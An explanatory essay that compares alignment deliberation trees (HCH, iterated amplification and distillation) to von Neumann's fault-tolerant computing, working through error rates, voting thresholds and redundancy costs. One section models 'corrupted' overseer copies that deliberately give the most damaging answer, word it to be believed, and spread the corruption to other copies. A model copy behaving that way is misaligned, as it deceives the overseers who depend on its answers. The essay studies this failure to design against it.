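# Fault-tolerant computation from unreliable components as an analogy for deliberation trees

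## What is a deliberation tree, and why does its size make errors a problem?

A deliberation tree is a way of answering a hard question through many small pieces of thinking. One person, or a model that has learned to imitate that person, breaks the question into easier ones, hands those to copies, and combines the answers. Each copy can do the same with its own question. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that do what their users want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, developed it in a series of essays from 2016 onwards and then in experiments at OpenAI.

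The tree was his response to a problem in training machine-learning systems. Engineers need some way to judge a system's output, and for many tasks nobody can. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. No single person can do such work or judge someone else's attempt at it, and waiting years for the results is too slow for training. A team might manage what one person can't, and the tree is a team in which the same person fills every position.

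In one of Christiano's examples, someone asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and a question-answering program can't answer. A person with access to the program can still find out by asking it smaller questions that it can answer. She asks how to measure solubility, and learns that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), divides one by the other, and writes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

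The person in this example is the *overseer*, a term that also covers a model that has learned to imitate one. A *call* is one question put to one copy of the overseer. If copies of the overseer had answered the three subquestions, the result would be a tree of four calls, with one level below the root. The designer chooses how much thinking goes into a call. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders describes a human overseer who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each question, and whose main qualification is trying to be helpful.

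Harder questions need more levels. Christiano and his co-authors sketch a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. The overseer at the root asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The copy answering the cost question asks about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the copy answering the construction question looks for comparable projects and works out how this one differs. Whoever combines answers has to make value judgements, such as how much extra waiting time a cheaper line is worth.

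Christiano calls a tree with endless levels HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build this, but Christiano meant it as a definition of what a person's considered judgement would be if time were no limit. It was the most precise definition he had in 2016.

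### Amplification and distillation

*Capability amplification* combines many calls to a weak agent into one stronger but slower agent. The salt-and-sugar exchange is an example. A tree with ten subquestions per question grows tenfold with every level, so deep trees require a lot of computation. To address this, Christiano proposes *distillation*, in which engineers train a fast model to imitate the tree's output. The overseer then builds the next tree from copies of that model.

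*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, compares this loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a search that consults the network many times finds better ones, and the network then learns to predict the moves the search chose. Christiano replaces the search with a person. In Cotra's example, the goal is a superhuman personal assistant. A person first trains a model to do the job as she would. She then gives one copy the team's meeting schedule, another the client's lunch order and another the budget, and combines their answers into better decisions than she could make alone. A second model learns to reproduce those decisions quickly. She then works with copies of the second model to train a third, and so on.

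Each round adds one level of splitting, but each copy of the model already approximates the tree beneath it. After six rounds, the model therefore approximates a tree six levels deep, although no one has run the full tree. Christiano and his co-authors describe the end product as an approximation to an exponentially large team of copies of the human. One of Cotra's conditions for success is that amplification and distillation both robustly preserve alignment.

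### Mistaken answers and corrupted ones

An overseer's answer is *mistaken* if she is trying to help but gets it wrong, as when the copy with the salt question misreads a table and reports 36 grams instead of 360. Her answer is *corrupted* if she stops trying to help and reports whatever figure will do the most harm.

In 2016 Christiano worried mainly about corruption, because his scheme had to produce an agent that keeps trying to do what its user wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he defines intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". Such an AI can still get things wrong, and Saunders stresses that Christiano never promised an agent free of misunderstandings, or even one that would never do anything catastrophic. So when Christiano wrote about reliability in October 2016, he modelled the agent as benign with probability 1−ε and replaced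 by an adversary with probability ε, without including honest mistakes.

Saunders lists several things that could turn a helpful overseer into an adversary halfway through a question: a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or some human equivalent of the doctored images that fool image classifiers. The overseer might come across one by chance, or an attacker might plant it in the question. A corrupted copy of the overseer can then try to spread the attack to other copies through the answers it returns. Saunders adds that the more copies work on a problem, the higher the chance that one of them is corrupted.

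It is less clear why corruption should be random, as it is in the lottery. An overseer who is benign on every possible input would have an ε of zero, and one who is corrupted by a particular argument will presumably be corrupted by it every time. Some random failure does seem unavoidable, because people have off days and no training procedure reproduces its target exactly. But the lottery is an assumption about how overseers fail, and the arithmetic below depends on it.

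### The arithmetic

Suppose that each call fails with probability ε, that the failures are independent, and that any failed call spoils the final result. The tree succeeds only if all N calls do, which happens with probability (1−ε)^N. So

P(failure) = 1 − (1−ε)^N.

An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives an example based on Christiano's work. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time and a process combines ten of its decisions, the process fails 9.6% of the time. The process may be far more capable than the model alone, but it fails nearly ten times as often.

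When ε is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−εN), so the failure rate depends almost entirely on the product εN. While εN is well below one, the failure rate is roughly εN. Once N reaches about 1/ε, the tree is more likely to fail than not.

A tree with ten subquestions per question and six levels below the root has N = 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 calls. If the error rate per call, ε, is one in a million, which would be very good for a human, then εN is 1.11 and the tree fails about 67% of the time. The table shows how quickly the failure rate rises as the tree grows, and how reliable each call would have to be to keep the whole tree's failure rate at 1%.

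| Levels below the root | Calls | Failure of the tree at ε = one in a million | ε needed for 1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 0.01% | 9 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 11,111 | 1.1% | 9 in 10 million |
| 5 | 111,111 | 10.5% | 9 in 100 million |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | 67% | 9 in a billion |
| 7 | 11,111,111 | over 99.99% | 9 in 10 billion |

Every further level demands a tenfold better overseer. Independence, oddly, matters little at this stage. The product εN is an upper limit on the failure rate however the errors are related, and if copies tend to fail together the true figure is lower, because the failures bunch up in fewer trees. (The harm from shared errors comes later, when someone tries to fix a bad answer by asking another copy.)

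The assumption that any failure is fatal is too strong, at least for mistakes. The overseer above the copy that reported 36 grams will write that sugar is more than fifty times as soluble as salt. That figure is badly wrong, but the overseer still correctly answers that sugar is more soluble. If the copy had added a zero instead of dropping one, the overseer would have answered salt.

If only a fraction h of failed calls do real damage, hε replaces ε in the formula. When h is 1 in 100, the six-level tree fails 1.1% of the time instead of 67%, but adding two levels brings the failure rate back to 67%.

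Depth stops being a problem only if overseers catch bad answers on the way up. Say that an overseer who receives a bad sub-answer passes the damage on with probability p. An error k levels down then reaches the root with probability p^k, and there are 10^k calls at that level, so the expected number of errors that reach the root is roughly

ε × (1 + 10p + (10p)² + (10p)³ + …).

If p is below one in ten, this sum stays below a fixed limit however deep the tree goes. If p is one in twenty, the sum never exceeds 2ε. If p is one in two, the six-level tree fails about 2% of the time, and each extra level multiplies that rate by about five until failure is nearly certain. Some checks of this kind take little work. One task in Christiano and colleagues' experiments was to find the shortest route through a network. The overseer tested whether the point a copy named as the next step was adjacent to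 the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

This reassurance mostly doesn't apply to corrupted copies. A corrupted copy picks the most damaging answer and words it so that the overseer above will believe it, which pushes both h and p towards one. The harsh formula may therefore be about right for corrupted answers.

### Why each round multiplies the error rate again

One might hope that distillation resets the count. The expensive tree is gone after training, and only one fast model remains. But that model learned from the tree's answers, bad ones included, and the next tree calls it ten times. Write ε₀ for the overseer's own error rate, ε_t for the error rate of the model after t rounds, and δ for whatever error the training adds. While all of these are small,

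ε_(t+1) ≈ ε₀ + 10ε_t + δ.

If each round uses ten calls, the overseer and first model each fail once in a million, and distillation is perfect (δ = 0), the model's error rate is 11 in a million after one round, 111 after two, and 1,111 after three. After six rounds the approximation breaks down because it gives a number above one. The exact calculation gives the same 67% as before, because the sixth model stands in for the six-level tree. Christiano remarked that the failure probability could quickly approach one even if it started out exponentially small. From a starting rate of one in a trillion, this takes about twelve rounds.

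The 2018 experiments show this problem arising from ordinary mistakes. In one task, the model had to say where an item would end up after k repetitions of the same shuffle of up to 64 items. The overseer, here a short hand-written program, split a question about 2k repetitions into two questions about k repetitions, so each doubling added a level to the tree. Christiano and colleagues found that the distilled model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system at one depth was also slightly less accurate than the model one level down, because it needed several of the model's answers to be right at once. These losses were small, and across five such tasks the models learned almost as quickly as models trained directly on the correct answers. Because a program did the splitting, however, the experiments included no component that could stop trying to help.

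Distillation might also reduce errors, because a model trained on answers that are nearly all good could learn the good pattern and leave out the rare lapse, much as a student can learn correct spelling from a book with a few misprints. Rare errors matter less if the model learns from rewards instead of by imitation. Christiano points out that an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by only about 0.01, so a strongly undesirable action still scores badly. Neither point is a guarantee, because a model will learn an error that the overseer makes consistently on some type of question.

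*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates the related risk that oversight fails somewhere when it proceeds through several levels, each supervising a stronger system. It also derives the number of levels that makes success most likely. In its numerical examples, the success rate is below 52% when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer, and it falls further as that gap grows. (Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means scoring about ten points out of eleven.) The percentage doesn't carry over to a tree of cooperating copies, because the paper models a contest between overseers and the systems they supervise. The structure is similar, though, because each added level is another step that has to succeed.

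### The analogy with computers

In 2016, Christiano compared long deliberations to large computations, which are also almost guaranteed to contain some errors. A computer can repeat the same work several times and correct whatever goes wrong, so theorists can treat even enormous computations as essentially perfect. Christiano hoped that similar redundancy would correct the errors in a deliberation. He called this task *reliability amplification*, which means combining several agents that rarely fail into one that fails even more rarely. He expected it to be harder than in computing, where two working circuits produce the same bit. Two sensible people may give different, equally good answers, so the copies would have to negotiate a common answer before they could outvote a bad one. If that couldn't work, he wrote, cascading failures might make the whole plan of building a powerful aligned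 agent out of weak ones fail.

John von Neumann proved in the 1950s that reliable machines can be built from unreliable parts, but his proof required each part to fail less often than a fixed rate, the *error threshold*. The comparison leaves out this condition. Adding redundancy makes the machine more reliable only when its parts fail less often than the threshold, and even then the last parts in the chain set a floor on the machine's failure rate. The threshold doesn't shrink as the machine grows, whereas in the table above, each new level of a deliberation tree requires an overseer ten times better than the last. Is there an error rate for overseers, the same for a tree of a thousand calls as for a tree of a billion, below which redundancy would keep the tree reliable?

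## How did von Neumann build reliable machines from unreliable parts?

Such a rate exists for machines made of logic gates. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) described two ways to build a dependable machine from gates that fail at random, and calculated the gate failure rate each can tolerate. The text comes from five lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and was published in 1956. By "organisms" he meant networks of simple parts that pass signals to one another, such as vacuum tubes or idealised nerve cells.

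In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he had explained why such a theory was necessary. In formal logic, the length of a proof doesn't affect its validity, but every step a machine takes has some chance of going wrong, so a longer computation is more likely to contain an error. Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer might need 10¹² operations for a typical problem. Engineers at the time considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in a billion operations, and at that rate the computer would make about a thousand errors per problem.

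Engineers dealt with faulty components by making errors as conspicuous as possible, so that someone could find the faulty part and replace it at once. Von Neumann noticed that living things do the opposite. A human nervous system keeps running despite its malfunctions, through something like 10²⁰ nerve firings in a lifetime. To design a machine like that, he had to treat error as "an essential part of the process under consideration", as important as the machine's logic. He thought his treatment of error was unsatisfactory and ad hoc, and hoped that a theory resembling thermodynamics would replace it.

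In von Neumann's model, every wire carries a yes or a no, and each gate gives the opposite of its correct output with probability ε, independently of the other gates. The model only needs to cover values of ε up to one half, because a gate that is wrong more often than that can be used as a gate for the opposite function.

Von Neumann's simplest example is a gate that stores a single yes by feeding its output back into itself. If the gate fails 1% of the time, the stored answer has about a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles, and after 500 it is no better than a coin toss. He called such an output irrelevant rather than incorrect, because it no longer depends on the input.

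### The majority gate

Suppose three wires carry copies of the same signal, and each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A *majority gate* outputs whichever value at least two of the three copies have. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3η²(1−η), and all three are wrong with probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³.

The gate itself fails with probability ε. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

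η′ = (1−ε)(3η²−2η³) + ε(1−3η²+2η³) = ε + (1−2ε)(3η²−2η³).

Now take three independent copies of this output, feed them into another majority gate, and repeat. To find where the error rate settles, set η′ equal to η. One solution is η = 1/2, because a gate can't extract anything from three coin tosses. Dividing out that solution leaves

(1−2ε)η² − (1−2ε)η + ε = 0,

and the quadratic formula gives

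η = 1/2 ± 1/2·√((1−6ε)/(1−2ε)).

The square root is real only if ε is at most 1/6, and at exactly 1/6 both solutions merge with η = 1/2. Below 1/6, a signal that starts with an error rate under 1/2 settles at the smaller solution. A signal that starts out mostly wrong settles at the larger one, which is one minus the smaller. Above 1/6, every signal's error rate settles at 1/2.

The table follows a signal that starts out wrong 20% of the time.

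| Rounds of voting | Signal error at ε = 0.01 | Signal error at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 0.1119 | 0.2624 |
| 2 | 0.0441 | 0.3023 |
| 3 | 0.0155 | 0.3313 |
| 4 | 0.0107 | 0.3539 |
| 5 | 0.0103 | 0.3723 |
| 10 | 0.0103 | 0.4298 |
| 20 | 0.0103 | 0.4762 |

If the gates are reliable enough, five rounds of voting remove nearly all the error that voting can remove, but if they aren't, each added round moves the error rate closer to 50%.

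The 1/6 comes from the case where a signal is only slightly better than chance, with η = 1/2 − d for some small d. A perfect majority gate multiplies the margin d by 3/2, and an imperfect gate's failures multiply it by a further 1−2ε. The margin grows only if 3/2 × (1−2ε) is greater than 1, which means that ε is less than 1/6.

This helps interpret a claim that the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann made in 1951, in work that von Neumann thanked them for. According to a passage from the book *Turing's Cathedral*, quoted in the blog post *reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), they showed that a signal could gradually improve even with components that were right only 51% of the time. This is true if the signals are right 51% of the time and the majority gates comparing them are perfect. Twelve rounds then bring the error below one in a thousand, though this takes 3¹², or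 531,441, independent copies of the signal. The claim can't be true of gates that are right only 51% of the time, because their error rate would be far above the threshold.

Even below the threshold, the error never falls to zero, because the network's output comes from one last gate that fails with probability ε however good its inputs are. For small ε, the error settles at about ε + 3ε². At ε = 0.01, the last gate contributes 0.0100 of the final 0.0103, and the remaining 0.0003 comes from cases where at least two of its three inputs were wrong.

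### Correcting errors while computing

A gate that receives three copies of one signal can correct errors in it but computes nothing new. To compute, a gate has to combine different signals, so a single wrong input may make the output wrong. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability η, the output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η. Errors therefore accumulate along a long chain of such gates until the signal is lost.

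Von Neumann therefore alternated voting and computing. He took three copies of everything up to a given step, put a majority gate on each triple of matching signals, and passed the cleaned signals to the gate that does the next piece of work. The error doesn't grow from step to step as long as

ε + 3η′ ≤ η,

where η′ is the error after the vote. This has a useful solution only if ε is below 0.0073, or about 1 in 137. If the gates fail 0.41% of the time, for example, the machine's outputs stay within an error of 2%, however long the chain is.

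He pointed out that the figure 0.0073 isn't fundamental, because a designer could raise it by voting more than once at each step. The limit of 1/6 is firmer, because above it a majority gate's output can't be more reliable than its inputs, even in the best case. Later work found the exact limits for other kinds of gates.

The difficulty with this design is its size. Each further step triples the number of gates needed for the steps before it, so a computation with μ consecutive steps needs roughly 3^μ gates. For 160 steps, which von Neumann didn't think excessive, that is about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, concluded that the scheme was of logical importance only. But he also thought it was the more elegant of the two because it deals directly with what he called the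 "Who will watch the watchman" problem. Repeating a calculation and taking one vote at the end isn't enough, because the parts used to take the vote are also unreliable.

### Multiplexing

Von Neumann's second design, *multiplexing*, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same message. The message is "yes" if nearly all the wires carry "yes", and "no" if nearly none do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each gate is replaced by a row of N gates, each taking a different wire from each incoming bundle, so a few bad gates affect only a few wires.

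Errors can still build up from one row to the next. In von Neumann's example, three bundles of five wires enter a row of majority gates. Two of the bundles should carry yes, but each has one wrong wire, in a different position. The third bundle correctly carries no. Two of the five output wires will then be wrong, up from one in each yes bundle. After a few such rows, the message is in the undecided zone.

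Von Neumann added a *restoring* stage after each computing stage. It splits each of the N wires in a bundle into three, shuffles the copies, and feeds them in groups of three into N majority gates. If a fraction α of the wires was wrong before this stage, about 3α² − 2α³ are wrong afterwards, plus any errors the restoring gates introduce. Ignoring those gate errors, an error rate of 10% drops to 2.8%. The stage corrects the most wires when about 21% are wrong, reducing the error rate to roughly 12%. Von Neumann compared it to the amplifiers in an electrical circuit, which add no information but keep the signal strong enough to use.

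The shuffle is essential. Without it, the three inputs of a majority gate could all be copies of the same wire, so they would be right or wrong together. In a machine with feedback, a mistake could also return to the gate that made it, and the machine would keep repeating the mistake. Von Neumann admitted that he had avoided the question of which shuffles are good enough. He proposed one he found plausible, without a proof.

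For the numerical results he switched to gates that output no only when both inputs are yes, now called NAND gates. Because a NAND gate reverses the message, restoring it takes two rows, and each gate of the original design becomes three rows of N gates. He found it best to count a bundle as yes if at least 93% of its wires carry yes, and as no if at most 7% do. The gates must then fail less than 1.07% of the time. Above that rate, the risk of malfunction stays above some fixed level however many wires are used. He calculated how often one multiplexed gate would malfunction if its component gates failed 0.5% of the time. The editor of the 2010 edition found a mistake in one of the printed formulas and recalculated the figures, which came out somewhat higher.

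| Wires in each bundle | Chance of malfunction, von Neumann | Chance of malfunction, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The probability of malfunction falls so fast as wires are added because a malfunction requires an unusually large share of the gates to fail at once. With N wires, the margin between the usual number of wrong wires and the number that ruins the message is 0.062√N standard deviations, or about two for 1,000 wires and nearly nine for 20,000.

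Multiplexing also avoids the limit imposed by the last gate, because the final output is a bundle of wires that no single gate can spoil. The limit returns if the machine has to end in a single wire, because a last gate must then reduce the bundle to one yes or no.

Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating 200,000 times a second. To make only one error in eight hours, the machine can fail only once in 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, which he estimated takes bundles of 14,000 wires. Making the bundles a quarter larger makes the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. He then considered a human brain, assuming a generous number of parts and allowing one serious error in 10,000 years. That requires roughly two trillion times as many operations between errors as in the computer, but the bundles only have to double, to 28,000 wires. In both cases the gates fail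 0.5% of the time.

With three rows of gates and bundles of 20,000 wires, each gate in the original design still becomes 60,000 gates. Von Neumann thought this impractical with the technology of his day but not unreasonable for nerve cells, which are much smaller than vacuum tubes. The threshold was a bigger problem. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who helped found the theory of nerve networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

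His argument for multiplexing also isn't a complete proof. He reported the results of the main calculation without carrying it out, and the analysis assumes that the shuffle works.

### Triple modular redundancy

Engineers wanted a method that didn't need thousands of copies. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) studied computers for space and military use, where nobody can make repairs during a mission. They dealt with permanent failures rather than the momentary faults von Neumann had considered. Their design divides a computer into modules, uses three copies of each, and passes the outputs through voting circuits before they reach the next module. It also triples the voting circuits, so that one broken voter doesn't stop the machine.

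If each module works with probability R and the voting circuits are perfect, the triple works with probability 3R² − 2R³. This is von Neumann's formula with ε = 0, written for successes instead of errors. The triple is more reliable than a single module only if R is above one half.

The result depends heavily on the size of the modules. Suppose a computer has a 37% chance of completing its mission without a breakdown. Three complete computers with a vote at the end have only a 31% chance. Dividing the same computer into 60 modules and tripling each one raises the chance to 95%. The same applies to a deliberation tree with a yes-or-no answer. Taking the majority answer from three runs of the six-level tree would raise its failure rate from 67% to about 75%. The voting has to happen within smaller pieces, while each is still mostly reliable.

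Smaller modules need more voting circuits, which can also fail. With voting circuits that work 99.9% of the time, Lyons and Vanderkulk found that about 1,000 modules was best, with each module about as likely to fail as the voting circuits attached to it. This gives a 98.8% chance of success and requires about six times the equipment of the original computer. With 67 modules, the chance is still 95%, and the machine is only 3.2 times the original size.

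### What these results assume

Both of von Neumann's designs depend on four assumptions about the parts and the task.

- Faults are independent. If three copies of a signal are each wrong 10% of the time, a perfect vote reduces the error to 2.8%, but only if the copies go wrong separately. If they always go wrong together, the error stays at 10%. Von Neumann mentioned a more realistic model, in which faults may depend on each other and on the state of the machine but a gate's chance of failing never exceeds ε in any state. He did his calculations with the simpler one. In both models, a faulty gate has no aim and can't wait for the moment when a fault would do the most damage.

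- The error rate ε holds for every input, and not just on average. Imagine a component that always fails on one input in a hundred and never on the others. Its average error rate is 1%, well below 1/6, but whenever the bad input arrives, every copy fails and the vote confirms the wrong answer. Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant ε unrealistic. A gate might fail more often on some inputs than on others, its error rate might change over time, and one neuron might be worse than the next. He didn't attempt the more complicated calculation.

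- Each signal has exactly one right value. Two correct copies of a wire always carry the same message, so a gate can compare them without understanding them. Because the signals have only two values and the number of copies is odd, there is also always a majority.

- The wiring and the design are correct. Von Neumann's method begins with a network that would give the right answer if its gates were perfect, and redundancy only protects that network from the failures of its gates. If the designer has made a mistake, all the copies contain it. Shannon observed that a single error in the wiring or the program of a computer will typically turn its output into gibberish, whereas a brain tolerates some disorder in how its neurons connect.

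## Where does the threshold lie, and what does redundancy cost in a tree?

Von Neumann's limit of 1/6 applied only to voting with three-input majority gates. He couldn't rule out that other gates, or other ways of connecting them, would tolerate more noise. Mathematicians later found exact limits for *formulas*, a class of machines with the same shape as a deliberation tree.

In a formula, each gate passes its output to only one other gate, so the wiring forms a tree with the final answer at the root. In a circuit, one output can feed many gates. A deliberation tree is a formula as long as each copy's answer goes only to the overseer who asked for it. If copies save their answers for others to look up, it becomes a circuit. Only the inputs can be reused in a formula. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Hajek and Weller (1991) allow a formula to read each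 input in as many places as it needs, without error. The counterpart in a deliberation tree would be facts that any overseer can look up.

These theorems use a weak definition of reliability. A formula computes reliably if its error rate stays below some fixed number under one half, however complicated the task, so being right 60% of the time is enough. This weakness matters less than it seems to, because anyone who can repeat the whole computation and count the votes without error can make the result as reliable as they like (Yang, 2024, *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*). Starting from 60%, 231 runs are enough to bring the error below 1%.

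### The exact thresholds

Hajek and Weller proved that the limit on the gate error rate is 1/6 for formulas with three-input gates of any kind. Formulas can reliably compute any function below that rate, but they cannot reliably compute complicated functions at or above it.

The proof of the upper limit considers a function that depends on more than 3^(L−1) inputs, so at least one input must pass through L or more gates to reach the root. If the other inputs are fixed so that the answer depends on that one alone, the formula has to carry one bit through all those faulty gates. At error rates of 1/6 or more, no three-input gate does this better than a majority gate, and von Neumann had already shown that repeated majority votes then leave the output close to a coin toss.

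The construction that works up to 1/6 requires every gate to fail with probability exactly ε, because it relies on errors cancelling out. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". Unger (2010) found this assumption unsatisfactory, since a manufacturer who can only make bad gates would have to make them all equally bad. For gates that fail with probability ε or less, the best guarantee Hajek and Weller could cite was an earlier result by Nicholas Pippenger, which works up to 0.08415. Overseers certainly won't all fail at the same rate, so about 8% is a safer figure than 17% to carry over to deliberation trees.

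Two-input gates tolerate less. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, studied formulas made of NAND gates, which output no only when both inputs are yes, and found a threshold of (3−√7)/4, or about 0.0886. The number comes out of a short calculation. Feed a NAND gate two independent copies of a signal that is yes with probability x. The output is yes with probability

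1 − ε − (1−2ε)x².

At one value of x, the output has the same probability as the input. A signal at that value carries no message, so the machine has to keep its yes signals on one side of it and its no signals on the other. This works only if the gate widens a small gap between them, which requires 2(1−2ε)x > 1 at that value. Substituting this into the equation for the unchanged value gives (1−ε)(1−2ε) > 3/4, and solving for ε gives the threshold.

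Evans and Pippenger note that adapting von Neumann's argument to NAND gates guarantees reliable computation only up to an error rate of 0.0119. Careful analysis raised that figure more than sevenfold for the same gates. Their proof of the upper limit covered only NAND gates and assumed noisy inputs. Unger's *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) removed both restrictions. The limit also depends on signals having just two values. Tan, Ho and Chuang's *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) showed that adding a third value, reserved for flagging errors, lets two-input gates work at error rates up to 1/6.

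Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended Hajek and Weller's result to every odd number of inputs k. The threshold is

β_k = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For three inputs, C(2, 1) is 2 and the formula gives 1/2 − 2/6 = 1/6. For five, C(4, 2) is 6 and the threshold is 1/2 − 8/30 = 7/30, or 23.3%. For seven, C(6, 3) is 20 and it is 1/2 − 32/140 = 19/70, or 27.1%. With 101 inputs it reaches 43.8%.

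Larger gates tolerate more noise because a vote among more signals amplifies a small majority more. The amplification factor rises from 3/2 with three inputs to 1.875 with five and about 2.19 with seven. The threshold is again the error rate at which the gate's own failures cancel this amplification.

### The loss of information

These calculations find the limit for particular gates, but there is also a general reason why a limit must exist. In *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, Pippenger (1988) measured how much information about one input reaches the root. A gate that fails with probability ε is equivalent to one that works perfectly with probability 1−2ε and outputs the result of a fair coin toss the rest of the time, since half of the tosses are correct. It therefore passes on at most a fraction 1−2ε of the information it receives.

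Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, tightened that fraction to (1−2ε)². The square arises because a wire that agrees with an input with probability 1/2 + d carries roughly 2.9d² bits of information about it, and a faulty gate multiplies d by 1−2ε. For example, if a wire that is right 60% of the time feeds a gate with ε = 0.1, the gate's output is right 58% of the time. The information drops from 0.029 bits to 0.0185, or 64% of the original.

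A gate can also gain information by combining its inputs. In a formula, the inputs of a gate come from separate branches that fail independently, so the gate receives at most the sum of what they carry. The best case at each gate is therefore a k-fold gain followed by a loss to (1−2ε)² of the total. When

(1−2ε)² ≤ 1/k,

the loss at least cancels the gain. If the function has n inputs, the amounts of information that reach the root about each of them then add up to no more than one bit, and at least one input gets no more than 1/n of a bit through. With a million inputs, the root would agree with that input at most about 50.06% of the time, even if the correct answer depended on nothing else.

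Equivalently, computation fails once ε reaches 1/2 − 1/(2√k), which is 34% for gates with ten inputs. Pippenger's original argument didn't cover circuits, where two inputs of a gate may depend on the same faulty gate and so not fail independently. Tomás Feder soon extended the argument to circuits, and Evans and Schulman's stronger bound holds for them too.

| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Error rate at which every circuit fails |
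|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

A formula is a special kind of circuit, so the threshold for circuits lies between the two columns. According to Yang, nobody has found it for gates with any number of inputs. Unger conjectured that for two-input gates it is the same as the threshold for formulas. If so, sharing results wouldn't let a circuit built from these gates tolerate more noise than a formula can.

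A machine can compute reliably only if its components' error rate stays under a limit that is below one half. A telephone line that garbles 49% of its bits, by contrast, can still carry a message, though slowly, if the sender encodes it well enough. Pippenger attributes the difference to communication theory's assumption that the sender and receiver have unlimited, error-free computation. Inside a machine, the parts that decode the message are as unreliable as the parts that garbled it.

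### The cost of redundancy

Von Neumann's multiplexing turns a circuit of N gates into one of roughly N log N gates. Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, explains the logarithm. In a computation of N steps, groups of about log N faults will occur somewhere by chance, so each crucial piece of information must be spread over at least that many parts. If gates fail 1% of the time, a given group of three will all fail together once in a million tries. A machine with a million such groups should expect to lose one, and a machine with a trillion groups needs more than six gates in each.

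This redundancy is unavoidable for some tasks. The Soviet mathematicians Dobrushin and Ortyukov stated this in 1977, but their proof contained errors. In 1991 Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, gave a correct proof for one function, determining whether the number of yes inputs is odd or even. Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, then proved that in general a function needs at least a constant times s log s gates, where s is its sensitivity, the number of inputs that could each change the answer on their own. An audit of a million lines of code for a single fatal flaw has a sensitivity of a million, because any one line can change the verdict from safe to unsafe. But Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that for "almost all" functions, in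 a certain sense, noise increases the number of gates by only a constant factor.

A formula can't spread the overhead this way, because it can't use a result twice. Suppose that in the six-level tree, with ten subquestions per question, every overseer puts each subquestion to three copies and takes the majority answer. Each of those copies does the same, with fresh copies of its own. A tree d levels deep then has 3^d times as many calls at its lowest level, or 729 times as many when d is six. The total rises from 1.1 million calls to 754 million.

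Overseers don't have to vote at every level, though. Pippenger observed that if gates rarely fail, the most efficient time to correct errors is when the error rate has grown from ε to about √ε, because one vote brings it most of the way back. The next table applies this to overseers who fail once in a million calls. It assumes that failures are independent, that one wrong sub-answer spoils the answer above it, and that a vote goes wrong when two of its three copies fail. The overseer who asks the question takes the vote within the same call.

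| Levels with three copies per question | Calls | Failure of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,111,111 | 67% |
| Level 3 only | 3,333,111 | 0.38% |
| Levels 2 and 4 | 9,993,311 | 0.0011% |
| All six levels | 754,137,931 | 0.0001% |

One round of voting halfway down the tree removes nearly all of the risk and only triples the work. A subtree that starts at level 3 contains 1,111 calls and fails about once in 900 attempts, so two out of three copies rarely fail together.

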